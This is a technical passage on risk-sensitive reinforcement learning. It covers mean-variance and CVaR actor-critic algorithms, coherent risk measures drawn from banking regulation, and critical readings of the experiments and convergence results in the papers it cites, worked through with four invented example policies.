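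The four invented policies show a further problem. With c = 20, an agent that chooses B and C equally often has a mean of 11.14 and a variance of 19.98. This meets the limit and beats B's mean of 10.8, but no value of λ will lead the actor to it. Because L contains the term λV², a mixture of two policies always scores less than the better of the two, for any fixed λ above zero. The actor therefore moves towards pure B or pure C. The multiplier λ rises while the actor picks C, whose variance is too high, and falls while it picks B, whose variance is below the limit. The agent would keep switching between the two, with λ hovering around 0.049. The convergence proof assigns a single limiting policy to each λ, but here there are two, because B and C are both local maxima when λ is close to 0.049.

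### Average reward needs only one run

Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh also treat undiscounted tasks that never end. The aim is to maximise the average reward per step, ρ, subject to a limit on the long-run variance of individual rewards. This variance is m − ρ², where m is the average squared reward.

Both obstacles vanish in this setting. The square of a single reward does not involve later rewards, so there is no cross term and no ∇v(S′). Both gradients also weight each state in the same way, by how often it occurs in the long run. The agent keeps running averages of R and R², and the two temporal-difference errors become

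δ = R − ρ + v(S′) − v(S)

δ₂ = R² − m + u(S′) − u(S)

where v and u now measure how much the future rewards and squared rewards from a state exceed their long-run averages. The actor can then learn from a single run:

θ ← θ + ζ [ (1 + 2λρ) δ − λ δ₂ ] ∇log π(A|S)

The expression (1 + 2λρ)R − λR² equals R − λ(R − ρ)² plus a constant. The algorithm is therefore a standard actor-critic that subtracts from each reward a penalty proportional to its squared distance from the average, and raises or lowers λ to enforce the limit on variance. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh note that the discounted version of per-step variance can be treated the same way.

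This algorithm is simpler because it addresses a different risk. If the risk in the total matters, as in the earlier coin-toss example, the second run is useful because it accounts for that risk, which the simpler algorithm cannot do.

### Keeping track of the reward so far

Even the variance of the total doesn't always require a second run. Tamar and Mannor consider tasks in which every run eventually ends, and use a fixed λ instead of a limit on variance. Sato, Kimura and Kobayashi had published an actor-critic for this criterion in 2001, but their critic could not generalise between states, so it was unsuited to large problems.

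Tamar and Mannor's version rests on a simple split. At step n, the return consists of the reward that the agent has already collected, Cₙ, and the rest, Gₙ. Its square is

G² = Cₙ² + 2CₙGₙ + Gₙ²

The next action can't change Cₙ, so the first term drops out of the gradient. Without discounting, this leaves

∇U = E[ Σ ( u(Sₙ, Aₙ) + 2Cₙ q(Sₙ, Aₙ) ) ∇log π(Aₙ|Sₙ) ]

This form replaces the problematic ∇v(S′) with Cₙ, which the agent can add up as it goes along. With discounting, the same split works if the first term is weighted by γ²ⁿ and the second by γⁿ. The obstacle in the discounted problem therefore comes from one way of writing the gradient rather than from variance itself, although an agent whose runs never end would have to cut them off at some point.

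Tamar and Mannor object that the perturbation method needs two runs for each gradient and converges to a local optimum of an objective that contains the critic's errors, which may be large if the features are poor. Their algorithm avoids the second problem by using compatible features. The gradient depends on the action values only through their weighted products with the components of ∇log π. If the critic's features include those components, the critic's best fit has exactly the same products as the true values, so its individual values can be wrong without biasing the gradient. Tamar and Mannor prove that, under their assumptions, the algorithm converges to a local optimum of the true mean minus λ times the true variance.

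Tamar and Mannor's critic weights some of its errors by the reward so far, and they assume that these weights are positive on average for every state and action. They say that one can easily ensure this by adding a constant to every reward. But if some runs last longer than others, a constant per step favours long runs and changes both the mean and the variance that the agent is optimising. The printed actor update also has two signs reversed relative to the paper's own gradient formula, which is correct.

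For tasks that end, this result is stronger in theory because the algorithm uses one run and targets the true objective. But the paper contains no experiments, and a designer with a specific variance limit must find the right λ separately or add a multiplier update to the algorithm.

### The traffic-light experiment

Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh tested their algorithms on a simulated road network with four junctions in a 2×2 grid. The state is the queue in each lane and the time since its light turned red. With up to 20 vehicles per lane, there are about 10³² possible states, so the critic has to rely on features. The actions are the permitted combinations of lights. Each step has a cost that grows with the queues and waiting times, with more weight on prioritised lanes. The main roads carried 20 times as much traffic as the side roads.

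The discount factor was 0.9, the limit on variance was 20, and the nudge size ε was 0.2. Each algorithm learned for 500 iterations with runs of 150 steps. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh then froze each policy and ran it in 50 independent simulations. They compared each risk-sensitive algorithm with a risk-neutral counterpart that estimated its gradient in the same way.

The risk-sensitive algorithms had a higher mean cost but a lower variance, in both the discounted and the average-reward setting. The number of vehicles that reached their destination and the average waiting time at junctions were close to those of the risk-neutral algorithms. The Newton versions did better than the simpler ones, though they have to invert a matrix at every step. In 2013, Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh described the higher mean as a higher "reward", which would mean that both the mean and the variance improved. The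 quantity is a cost, as the journal version says, so the lower variance came with a worse average.

The theory predicts this trade-off, and the result shows that the algorithm can learn something useful with an approximate critic and a huge state space. But the test covers only one small network, one traffic pattern and one limit. The results are plotted without numerical means and variances, so a reader can't tell how much the mean cost rose for each unit of variance removed, or whether the agents met the limit of 20. Even with those numbers, 50 runs would give only a rough estimate of the variance. If costs are close to normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the true variance runs from about 0.7 to 1.55 times the measured one. The 50 simulations also test a single frozen policy, so they provide little evidence about whether another round of training would produce a policy with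 similarly low variance.

The experiment also didn't directly measure whether delays became steadier. The discounted algorithms limit the variance of a discounted total, and at γ = 0.9 the first 22 steps carry 90% of its weight. The reported waiting times are averages, which don't show whether delays varied less from driver to driver. Since traffic jams build up gradually, the experiment offers no evidence about rare disasters like policy C's.

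The three speeds were not very different in practice either. The multiplier's step size was 1/n and the actor's was 1/n^0.75, so after 500 iterations the actor's step size was less than five times as large as the multiplier's. The proof relies on this ratio growing without limit. Plots show two policy parameters settling quickly, which is encouraging, but a parameter can also stop moving because its step size has become small.

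### How fast it converges

When Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh published their proof, they knew of no results on how fast any actor-critic algorithm of this kind converges. Sangadi, Prashanth and Jagannathan (2024), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of an Actor-Critic Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*, provided one for a modified version. Their critic averages its later estimates instead of using the last one, and λ stays fixed. After n actor updates, the expected squared length of the gradient of L is at most

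C / n^(1/4)

where C is a constant that depends on the problem. A gradient of zero would mean that the policy had reached a stationary point.

The bound shrinks slowly, and halving it takes 16 times as many actor updates. Each update also requires two runs of the critic, and in the theorem the length of those runs grows in proportion to n, so halving the bound takes 256 times as much experience. Sangadi and colleagues count the total experience as growing 16-fold, which seems to leave out the longer critic runs. The rate is slow mainly because of the division by ε. A small ε magnifies the critic's errors and a large one adds bias, so ε has to shrink slowly, as 1/n^(1/4), while the critic's estimates improve. The critic is less of a bottleneck, since its own squared error falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps.

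An upper bound of this kind doesn't prove that the algorithm is slow in practice, and Sangadi and colleagues leave open whether a sharper analysis could improve it. The result also assumes that the critic's features can exactly represent the mean and the second moment at the start state. Most importantly for a designer who has a variance limit to meet, the result covers only the search for a good policy at a fixed value of the multiplier. How long the multiplier takes to reach the right value remains unknown.

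Sangadi and colleagues overstate the case for the perturbation when they say that the usual policy-gradient estimate does not work for variance, since Tamar and Mannor's formula is an estimate of this type for tasks that end. Their claim that per-step variance avoids the difficulty is better supported. Eldowa, Bisi and Restelli had already analysed an actor-critic for reward volatility in 2022, using ordinary gradients.

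### Later variants

The combination of perturbation and a learned multiplier also works with risk measures other than variance. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) applies it to limits on the worst outcomes. The algorithm must then also learn a quantile of the return, so it needs four speeds instead of three.

More recent work on variance has tended to return to a fixed penalty. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) builds on a method by Jain and colleagues, which learns from data collected under a different policy and trains a second critic to predict variance. The 2026 version drops that critic and estimates the variance for each state and action without assuming a particular form for it. The actor follows the usual policy gradient, with λ times the estimated variance subtracted from each action's value. The method needs one value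 critic, two learning speeds and no nudged policy.

The saving comes partly from a change in the objective. The penalty is the average of the variances that follow each action, so it leaves out the variance from the policy's random choice of first action, which Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh's criterion includes. A policy that chooses with equal probability between a certain return of 0 and a certain return of 10 would incur no penalty, even though its return has a variance of 25.

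## Axioms from finance, and the measures they favour

Ranking policies by variance can place D below A even though D returns more in every run. Researchers in finance tried to rule out such results by deciding in advance which properties a risk measure must have. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties and called any measure with all four coherent.

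In capital regulation, a supervisor decides how much money a bank must hold against a risky position. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, define the risk of a position as the amount of money the bank must add to make it acceptable. Below, ρ(X) is the score of a position X, and higher is better, so the required capital is −ρ(X). For example, a position that scores −80 needs 80 of capital.

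| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y) if X is at least as high as Y in every outcome |
| Translation invariance | ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) + m for any sure amount m |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(kX) = kρ(X) for any k ≥ 0 |
| Subadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) |

(Subadditivity gets its name from finance, where ρ usually measures risk rather than a score and the inequality points the other way.)

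### Do the reasons carry over to an agent?

Monotonicity means that if one position never does worse than another, a bank needs no more capital for it. The same reasoning applies to an agent if a higher return is always better. It fails only in cases like that of a manufacturer who wants identical components.

Translation invariance follows from the definition of risk as missing capital, since each dollar of cash added to the position reduces the shortfall by a dollar. Rewards often don't offset losses in this way. If a reward of −40 stands for a wrecked robot, collecting 40 extra cans won't repair it. A weaker consequence of the axiom still applies to rewards, namely that adding the same sure amount to every policy's return leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. That makes sense if the zero point of the reward is arbitrary, but less so if the agent has reserves. An investor with savings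 of 1,000 might accept a gamble that could lose 40, while one with savings of 50 might refuse it, but under a translation-invariant measure both would make the same choice.

Positive homogeneity makes the capital requirement proportional to the size of the position, and ensures that it doesn't depend on whether amounts are in dollars or cents. Föllmer and Weber find it questionable, because an acceptable position must then remain acceptable at any multiple of its size. For an agent, rescaling the rewards to stabilise training is only a change of units and shouldn't change which policy is best, though it did with variance. But a change of stakes can matter. Someone who would toss a coin to win 3 dollars or lose 1 might sensibly refuse to toss it to win 300,000 dollars or lose 100,000, and a positively homogeneous measure can't capture this.

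Several researchers therefore replaced positive homogeneity and subadditivity with a weaker condition, convexity:

ρ(kX + (1 − k)Y) ≥ kρ(X) + (1 − k)ρ(Y) for k between 0 and 1

Under a convex risk measure, splitting money between two positions never scores worse than the weighted average of their separate scores. The entropic criterion is convex, monotone and translation invariant, but it is not coherent.

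Subadditivity means that a bank with two positions needs no more capital than two banks with one position each. Otherwise, a bank could lower its requirement by splitting itself up. Subadditivity also applies to a company that adds up the returns of two delivery robots, or to an agent whose return is the sum of rewards from two tasks. It doesn't apply to an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two policies, because each run then produces the return of only one policy.

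### Value at risk

When Artzner and colleagues wrote, the usual measure in banking was value at risk, the α-quantile of the return. If a return has only a few possible values, more than one number can qualify as a quantile, so the definition needs some care. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, use

VaR_α(X) = the largest z for which P(X < z) ≤ α

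The return falls below this number in at most a share α of runs. VaR satisfies the first three axioms but not subadditivity.

For example, suppose each of two independent loans loses 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise loses nothing. At the 5% level, each loan alone has a VaR loss of 0, because a 4% chance of a loss is below the threshold. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so a bank that holds both has a VaR loss of 100. The bank could reduce its capital requirement from 100 to 0 by moving one loan into a subsidiary, even though the loans would be as risky as before.

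VaR can penalise pooling when losses are large and rare, as they are for loans and for policy C. It never does so for normally distributed returns at levels up to 50%, because VaR is then the mean minus a fixed number of standard deviations, as Föllmer and Weber show.

### The mean of the worst outcomes

CVaR, which bankers call expected shortfall, averages VaR over all levels up to α:

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_p(X) dp

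CVaR satisfies all four axioms. For a single loan, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 4% in which it loses 100 and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so the CVaR loss is 80. For the pair, both loans fail with probability 0.0016 and lose 200, and the rest of the worst 5% consists of losses of 100. The pair's CVaR loss is 103.2, well below the sum of 160 for the separate loans.

An equivalent formula is

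CVaR_α(X) = max over z of { z − (1/α) E[ max(z − X, 0) ] }

The maximum occurs at z = VaR_α(X). For policy C at the 5% level, the formula gives 12 − 20 × 0.01 × 52 = 1.6. It is useful because, for a fixed z, it contains only an ordinary average over runs.

A common shortcut is to describe CVaR as the mean of the returns below VaR. Föllmer and Weber state this only for continuous distributions, and it can be far off for others. C has a VaR of 12 and a CVaR of 1.6, but its only return below 12 is −40, so the shortcut gives −40. Including the returns equal to 12 raises the mean to 11.48, which is also wrong.

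| Policy | VaR, 5% | CVaR, 2.5% | CVaR, 5% | CVaR, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B: 12, rarely 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C: 12, very rarely −40 | 12 | −8.8 | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| D: 9, sometimes 40 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

VaR ranks C first, and C's score would still be 12 if its rare loss were 40 million. CVaR at the 5% level ranks D first and A second, but it places C above B because four fifths of C's worst 5% are ordinary returns of 12. C falls below B only when α is less than about 4.3%, and it ranks above D when α is more than about 17%. CVaR therefore guards against a rare disaster only if α is small enough for the disaster to make up much of the tail.

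### The move from VaR to expected shortfall

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for national authorities to implement, proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall in its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012). Its 2013 paper of the same title confirmed the plan and explained that banks' capital had been too low to absorb their trading losses in the financial crisis. The committee's objections included VaR's failure to capture tail risk and the incentive VaR had given banks to take on such risk. Policy C shows how that incentive works. A trader whose limit depends on 5% VaR can accept a 1% chance of any loss, however large, in exchange for a slightly higher usual return.

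Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank that uses its own models must calculate expected shortfall every day at the 97.5% level. This corresponds to α = 2.5%, at which C ranks last. The bank must also calibrate the calculation to the 12-month period of stress in which its portfolio would have lost the most, chosen from a history going back at least to 2007. The regulators thus changed the data as well as the measure, which matters because an average over the worst 2.5% of days in a calm year would still miss a crisis.

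Adoption has been slow. In June 2026, the European Commission delayed the new rules by three years to see how the US and Britain would implement them (Reuters, *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*, 2026). Banks can also use a standardised method instead of their own models, as BMO and UBS, which already follow the new rules, chose to do (Wood, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, 2026). Temporary relief from some requirements did little to encourage European banks to use their own models (Bautzer, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, 2026), and risk managers expect a further reform to increase that use only slightly (Wilkes, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, 2026).

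This reluctance is weak evidence against expected shortfall, because a bank that uses its own models must meet many other requirements, including tests of each trading desk's model. The Basel Committee also used 97.5% expected shortfall to calibrate the standardised method, so the measure can affect a bank's capital even if the bank never calculates it.

### Checking a forecast of the tail

A more direct objection is that expected shortfall is harder than VaR to backtest, or check against later returns. To backtest a 5% VaR, a supervisor can count how often daily returns fall below it, which should be about one day in 20. Expected shortfall depends on the average size of those rare losses, which is hard to estimate from a few bad days.

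The statistician Tilmann Gneiting raised a more formal problem with CVaR in 2011. A good way to compare forecasts is to penalise each one based on the forecast and the outcome, using a penalty whose average is lowest for the correct forecast. No such penalty exists for CVaR, though squared error works for the mean. For VaR, the penalty is α times the distance between the return and the forecast if the return is above the forecast, and 1 − α times that distance if it is below.

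No penalty on forecasts of CVaR alone has an average that is always minimised by the correct CVaR and by no other value. For example, a certain return of 8 and a gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.99 and 0 with probability 0.01 both have a CVaR of 8 at the 5% level. If such a penalty existed, a forecast of 8 would minimise its average for each of them, and therefore also for a coin toss between them. But the worst 5% of the coin toss consists of 0.5% zeros and 4.5% eights, so its CVaR is 7.2.

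The example matters to a learning agent for two reasons. First, the agent can lower its CVaR by randomising between two policies that score equally well, even though CVaR never penalises pooling. Second, its critic cannot learn CVaR by minimising a loss on a single prediction, though it can learn a mean from squared error and VaR from the quantile loss. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed in 2016 that a joint loss exists for VaR and CVaR, so a critic can learn the two together.

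Föllmer and Weber note that researchers disagree about how much this matters for backtesting. A penalty of this kind helps rank competing forecasts, but a supervisor who only wants to know whether one bank is too optimistic can compare the bank's forecast with its average loss on bad days.

If a measure has to be coherent, depend only on the distribution of returns and have a suitable penalty, the only candidates are expectiles, one of the measures in Luo and Delage's actor-critic. An expectile is the number e at which

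E[ max(X − e, 0) ] = k E[ max(e − X, 0) ]

for some k of at least 1. Shortfalls below e count k times as much as gains above it, and k = 1 gives the mean. With k = 19, D scores 9.2, A 8, B 3.9 and C 3.6.

Rare losses are hard to observe whichever risk measure is used. VaR is less sensitive to gaps in the data, but only because it doesn't depend on how large those losses are.

### When every risk-averse agent agrees

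Operations researchers have also studied comparisons that hold for a whole class of preferences, which avoids having to pick a single risk measure. A return X has first-order stochastic dominance over a return Y if, for every threshold, X is no more likely than Y to fall at or below it. Any agent that maximises the expected value of an increasing function of its return then likes X at least as much as Y.

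Second-order stochastic dominance requires this agreement only among risk-averse agents. Their utility functions are concave as well as increasing, so each extra unit of return is worth no more than the one before. Föllmer and Weber give an equivalent condition for X to dominate Y, which is that X's CVaR is at least as high as Y's at every level α.

Second-order dominance ranks only one of the six pairs of policies, placing D above A. In every other pair, the order under CVaR reverses at some α, as it does for B and C at 4.3%. Föllmer and Weber show that any convex measure that depends only on the distribution of returns respects second-order dominance. All such measures therefore rank D at least as high as A, but they may rank the other five pairs differently.

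VaR is consistent with first-order dominance but not with second-order dominance. A certain return of 11.48 has the same mean as C and no risk, so every risk-averse agent likes it at least as much as C. But at the 5% level, VaR is 11.48 for the certain return and 12 for C, so it ranks C higher.

Dominance also helps to repair semivariance, which can rank D below A if its weight is high enough. Mean-semideviation uses the square root instead:

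E[X] − λ √E[ max(E[X] − X, 0)² ]

Włodzimierz Ogryczak and Andrzej Ruszczyński showed in 1999 that this criterion respects second-order dominance when λ is at most 1. It is also coherent for the same range of λ.

### Weighting the quantiles

CVaR gives equal weight to all quantiles up to α and none to the rest. A spectral measure lets the weight decline gradually:

ρ(X) = ∫₀¹ w(p) VaR_p(X) dp

A spectral measure's weights w(p) must average 1, never be negative and never increase with p, so that a bad outcome counts at least as much as a better one. The mean is a spectral measure with a constant weight of 1. Subtracting a multiple of the Gini deviation from the mean also gives a spectral measure if the coefficient is at most 1. Spectral measures are coherent, and each is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. For example, an agent could maximise half the mean plus half the 5% CVaR,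 so that improving its ordinary runs still raises its objective.

A distortion measure reaches a similar result by changing the probabilities. It replaces the probability P(X ≤ x) with g(P(X ≤ x)), where g rises from 0 to 1, and then takes the mean. If g is concave, the measure is spectral, and w is the slope of g. For 5% CVaR, g(p) is 20p until it reaches 1. This raises the probability of C's −40 from 0.01 to 0.2, so C's CVaR is 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × 12 = 1.6. VaR is also a distortion measure, but its g jumps from 0 to 1 at α and so isn't concave, which is why VaR can penalise pooling.

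Alexander Cherny and Dilip Madan proposed the function g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ in 2009. The resulting score is the average return of the worst of n independent runs, so it is easy to explain to someone who doesn't know what a quantile is.

Entropic value at risk, or EVaR, is coherent but starts from the exponential function:

EVaR_α(X) = sup over β > 0 of { −(1/β) log( E[exp(−βX)] / α ) }

EVaR is the best lower bound on VaR that follows from Chernoff's inequality, which uses the average of exp(−βX) to limit the probability of very low returns. It is also never higher than CVaR at the same level.

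| Policy | CVaR, 5% | EVaR, 5% | Worst of ten runs | Mean − semideviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| C | 1.6 | −27.9 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 9.2 |

All four measures are coherent, and with these parameters they all rank D first and A second. But they differ on whether C's rare disaster is worse than B's more frequent failures, so a designer can't settle that question from the axioms.

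### A worst case over probabilities

Artzner and colleagues showed that scenario-based methods can produce any coherent measure. Under mild technical conditions, a coherent score is the lowest mean return over some set of alternative probability distributions Q. This is called the dual representation. For CVaR it is

CVaR_α(X) = min over Q of E_Q[X], with no probability multiplied by more than 1/α

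At the 5% level, a probability can be raised by at most a factor of 20. The mean for C is lowest when the probability of −40 is raised from 1% to 20%, which gives 1.6 again. For B, a factor of 10 is enough to make the return of 0 certain.

EVaR limits relative entropy instead, a measure of how far Q departs from the original distribution P:

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ log(Q/P) ]

The relative entropy of Q with respect to P is zero when the two are equal. EVaR is the lowest mean over all Q whose relative entropy is at most log(1/α), which is about 3.0 at the 5% level. This limit lets a single rare outcome gain much more probability than it can under CVaR. The probability of C's −40 rises from 1% to about 77%, which gives C an EVaR of −27.9. CVaR allows only those Q that multiply no probability by more than 1/α. All of these also satisfy EVaR's limit, so EVaR takes its minimum over a larger set and can't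 exceed CVaR.

The entropic criterion has no limit on Q, but it charges for relative entropy:

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)] = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + (1/β) KL(Q‖P) }

At β = 0.1, the worst case for C raises the probability of −40 to about 65%. The mean return falls to −21.6, the penalty for reweighting adds back 23.3, and C's score is 1.7. A lower β increases the penalty and brings the score closer to the ordinary mean, while a very high β brings it close to the worst possible return. The entropic criterion lacks positive homogeneity because, if all returns double, a given reweighting lowers the mean by twice as much but the penalty stays the same.

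Föllmer and Weber interpret the alternative distributions as plausible models that the decision-maker takes more or less seriously. Aversion to chance therefore also guards against wrong probabilities. An agent that maximises 5% CVaR guards against its model understating the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to 20. But none of the alternative distributions can include an outcome to which P gives zero probability, and the same is true when relative entropy is limited or penalised. If an agent has never seen C's −40 and its model therefore treats it as impossible, all three measures will score C at 12.

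## Learning policies that optimise CVaR

The difficulty in learning a policy with a high CVaR, the mean of the worst share α of returns G, is that which runs fall in that share depends on the policy the agent is still changing. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, solved this problem for investment portfolios by writing CVaR as the maximum of z − (1/α) E[ max(z − G, 0) ] over the threshold z.

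The slope of this expression in z is 1 − P(G < z)/α, so it rises while the share of runs with G below z is less than α, falls once that share exceeds α, and peaks at VaR. An agent can look for the best policy by maximising the expression over both z and the policy parameters θ.

With α = 5%, the four invented policies score as follows:

| Threshold z | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
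| 8 | 8 | −8 | −1.6 | 8 |
| 9 | −11 | −9 | −0.8 | 9 |
| 12 | −68 | −12 | 1.6 | −42 |

The highest number in each column is that policy's CVaR, and D has the highest CVaR in the table. But an agent that alternates between improving z and improving the policy may never find D. At z = 12 the best policy is C, and the best z for C is 12. Switching from C to D in a small share of runs doesn't help either, because D's usual return of 9 is lower than C's usual 12 and falls in the worst 5%. C is therefore a local maximum, and a gradient method can settle there with a CVaR of 1.6 instead of D's 9.

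### Only the worst runs count

The reasoning behind REINFORCE also gives a gradient for CVaR. With z at the VaR of the current policy,

∇CVaR = (1/α) E[ (G − z) 1{G < z} Σ ∇log π(A|S) ]

where 1{G < z} equals 1 for runs below the threshold and 0 for all others, and the sum covers the steps of the run. Changing θ also moves the VaR, but the slope with respect to z is zero at that point, so a small movement has no effect to first order.

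*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) introduced a sampled version. The agent completes N runs, takes the α-quantile of their returns as z, and averages over the αN runs below it. Since G − z is negative for these runs, where G is the run's return, the actor learns only by making their actions less likely, and runs with worse returns get more weight.

Suppose an actor chooses evenly among the four policies and α = 5%. The threshold is then 8, and the only returns below it are B's zeros and C's −40. B's zeros occur in 2.5% of runs and fall short of the threshold by 8, which contributes 0.2 before the division by α. C's −40 occurs in 0.25% of runs and falls short by 48, which contributes 0.12. The actor's update makes B and C less likely and A and D more likely.

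### An actor-critic that tracks what is still missing

Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, built actor-critic methods for a designer who wants a high mean but also a minimum CVaR. They later extended the work with Janson and Pavone in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*. The problem is to maximise E[G] subject to CVaR_α(G) ≥ d. As with the limit on variance, a multiplier λ turns the constraint into part of the objective:

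L = E[G] + λ ( z − (1/α) E[ max(z − G, 0) ] − d )

(Both papers measure costs, so their signs are reversed.)

The simpler of their methods has no critic. After each batch of N runs, it makes three updates, where F is the share of runs below z and M is the average shortfall below z, counting runs above z as zero:

1. Threshold: z ← z + η λ (1 − F/α)
2. Actor: θ ← θ + ζ × the average of [ G − (λ/α) max(z − G, 0) ] Σ ∇log π(A|S)
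3. Multiplier: λ ← λ − κ ( z − M/α − d )

At α = 5%, a run below the threshold z lowers it 19 times as much as a run above z raises it, so z settles where one run in 20 falls below it. The multiplier λ rises while the estimated CVaR is below d. If λ settles at its cap, the algorithm doubles the cap and continues.

A critic should allow the agent to learn after every step, but the shortfall max(z − G, 0) is known only at the end of a run. Chow and Ghavamzadeh therefore add a number s to the state. It starts at z and changes with each reward:

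s′ = (s − R)/γ

This is how much the run still has to earn, valued at the current step, to reach the threshold. For example, if z = 8, γ = 0.9 and the first reward is 2, the run still needs 6/0.9 = 6.67. When the run ends, the agent receives a final reward of −(λ/α) max(s, 0). The discounted total is then exactly G − (λ/α) max(z − G, 0), so the problem has become an ordinary one with a larger state. Each step works as follows:

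1. The actor picks an action based on both S and s, and the agent observes the reward and the next state.
2. The critic computes δ = R + γ v(S′, s′) − v(S, s) and updates its weights as usual.
3. The threshold moves in proportion to λ + [ v(S₀, z + ε) − v(S₀, z − ε) ] / (2ε), where S₀ is the start state.
4. The actor moves in proportion to δ ∇log π(A|S, s).
5. The multiplier λ moves according to z − d, and the end of the run supplies the correction for any shortfall.

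The perturbation in step 3 needs no extra experience, because s is one of the critic's inputs and the critic can therefore evaluate both thresholds. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh's variance algorithm needed a second run with a slightly perturbed policy. In another version, the agent adjusts z only at the end of the run, according to whether the return fell below it. The critic adapts fastest, followed by the threshold, the actor and the multiplier.

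### Why the policy needs the reward so far

Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that there is an optimal policy for CVaR that depends only on the time, the current state and the reward collected so far. A policy that ignores the reward collected so far can do worse.

Suppose a run begins with a bonus of either 8 or 0, with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between A and B. The designer requires a 5% CVaR of at least 8. After a bonus of 8, B is safe because the total is 8 even if B fails. Without the bonus, the agent should take A's certain 8. This plan always returns at least 8 and has a mean of 13.4. An agent that can't see the bonus must make the same choice in both cases. Always choosing B would produce a total of 0 in 5% of runs, and even choosing it occasionally would bring the CVaR below 8. The agent therefore has to take A every time, which gives a mean of 12.

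### Guarantees and experiments

Chow and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge to a locally optimal policy. For the actor-critic versions, the proof assumes that the critic's error vanishes and that the agent samples states with discounted frequencies. An agent that follows its policy doesn't sample states this way, and Chow and colleagues left that case to future work. The restriction to local optimality also matters in practice, as the trap at policy C shows.

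They tested the algorithms on a buyer who can accept the current price or wait, at a cost of 0.1 per step, for up to 20 steps. Between steps the price doubles with probability 0.65 and otherwise halves. The limit was 3 on the mean of the costliest 5% of runs. The batch size was 500,000 runs, and each finished policy was then simulated 10,000 times:

| Algorithm | Mean cost | Mean of costliest 5% |
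|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, risk-neutral | 1.18 | 4.46 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR limit | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Actor-critic, risk-neutral | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit, perturbed threshold | 1.33 | 2.15 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit, threshold set after each run | 1.34 | 2.21 |
| Actor-critic, VaR limit | 1.82 | 4.01 |

The actor-critic with a perturbed threshold reduced the tail cost by 36% and raised the mean cost by 19%. All three methods with a CVaR limit were more cautious than necessary, especially the policy gradient, which raised the mean cost by 70%. Chow and colleagues attribute this caution to local optima. The agent in the last row met its VaR limit, which allowed costs of 3 or more in at most 5% of runs, yet its mean and tail costs were both worse than those of the risk-neutral actor-critic.

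The second test used a simulator of advertising on a large company's website, with a reward of 1 for each click over 15 steps. Chow and colleagues required a 5% CVaR of at least 0.12 and used batches of a million runs. The risk-neutral actor-critic had a mean of 0.58 and a CVaR of 0, while the constrained one had a mean of 0.25 and a CVaR of 0.14. These figures can't all be correct as labelled. If the worst 5% of the constrained method's runs average more than zero, over 95% of its runs must include a click, so its mean would have to be at least 0.7. The numbers are more plausible if "CVaR" is the average of the lowest 95% of runs, but then the test provides little evidence about rare bad outcomes.

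### Most of the data goes to waste

Half a million runs is a lot for a problem with 20 steps. The CVaR gradient needs large batches because it uses only a small part of the data. At α = 5%, only five runs in a batch of 100 affect the update.

A batch of 100 runs of policy C has a 37% chance of including no disaster, in which case the agent estimates a CVaR of 12. There is also a 37% chance of exactly one disaster, which gives the correct estimate of 1.6. In the remaining 26% of batches, the estimate is −8.8 or lower. An agent needs about 300 runs of C to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster. If the actor is still choosing evenly among the four policies, it misses the disaster in 78% of batches of 100.

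The problem gets worse as α shrinks. For nested CVaR, the sample bounds in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) grow in proportion to 1/α². Lowering α from 10% to 1% therefore multiplies the bounds on required experience by 100.

### Blindness to success

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) also points out that an agent that learns only from its worst runs can't learn from its successes, even with more data.

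The four policies show how this happens. An actor that starts with equal probabilities on all four shifts probability away from B and C and adds it equally to A and D. Eventually it picks A and D about half the time each. The worst 5% of runs then all return 8, which is also the threshold, so every term in the gradient is zero. Always picking D would give a CVaR of 9, but D's returns are above the threshold, so they don't affect the update.

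Greenberg and colleagues call a flat stretch like this a tail barrier. If a share p of runs have the same lowest return, and p is greater than α, they show that the chance of escaping within n updates is at most

n exp( −2N(p − α)² )

With α = 5%, p = 25% and batches of 400 runs, the chance of escaping in a million updates is less than one in ten million. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because they estimate the flat tail more accurately.

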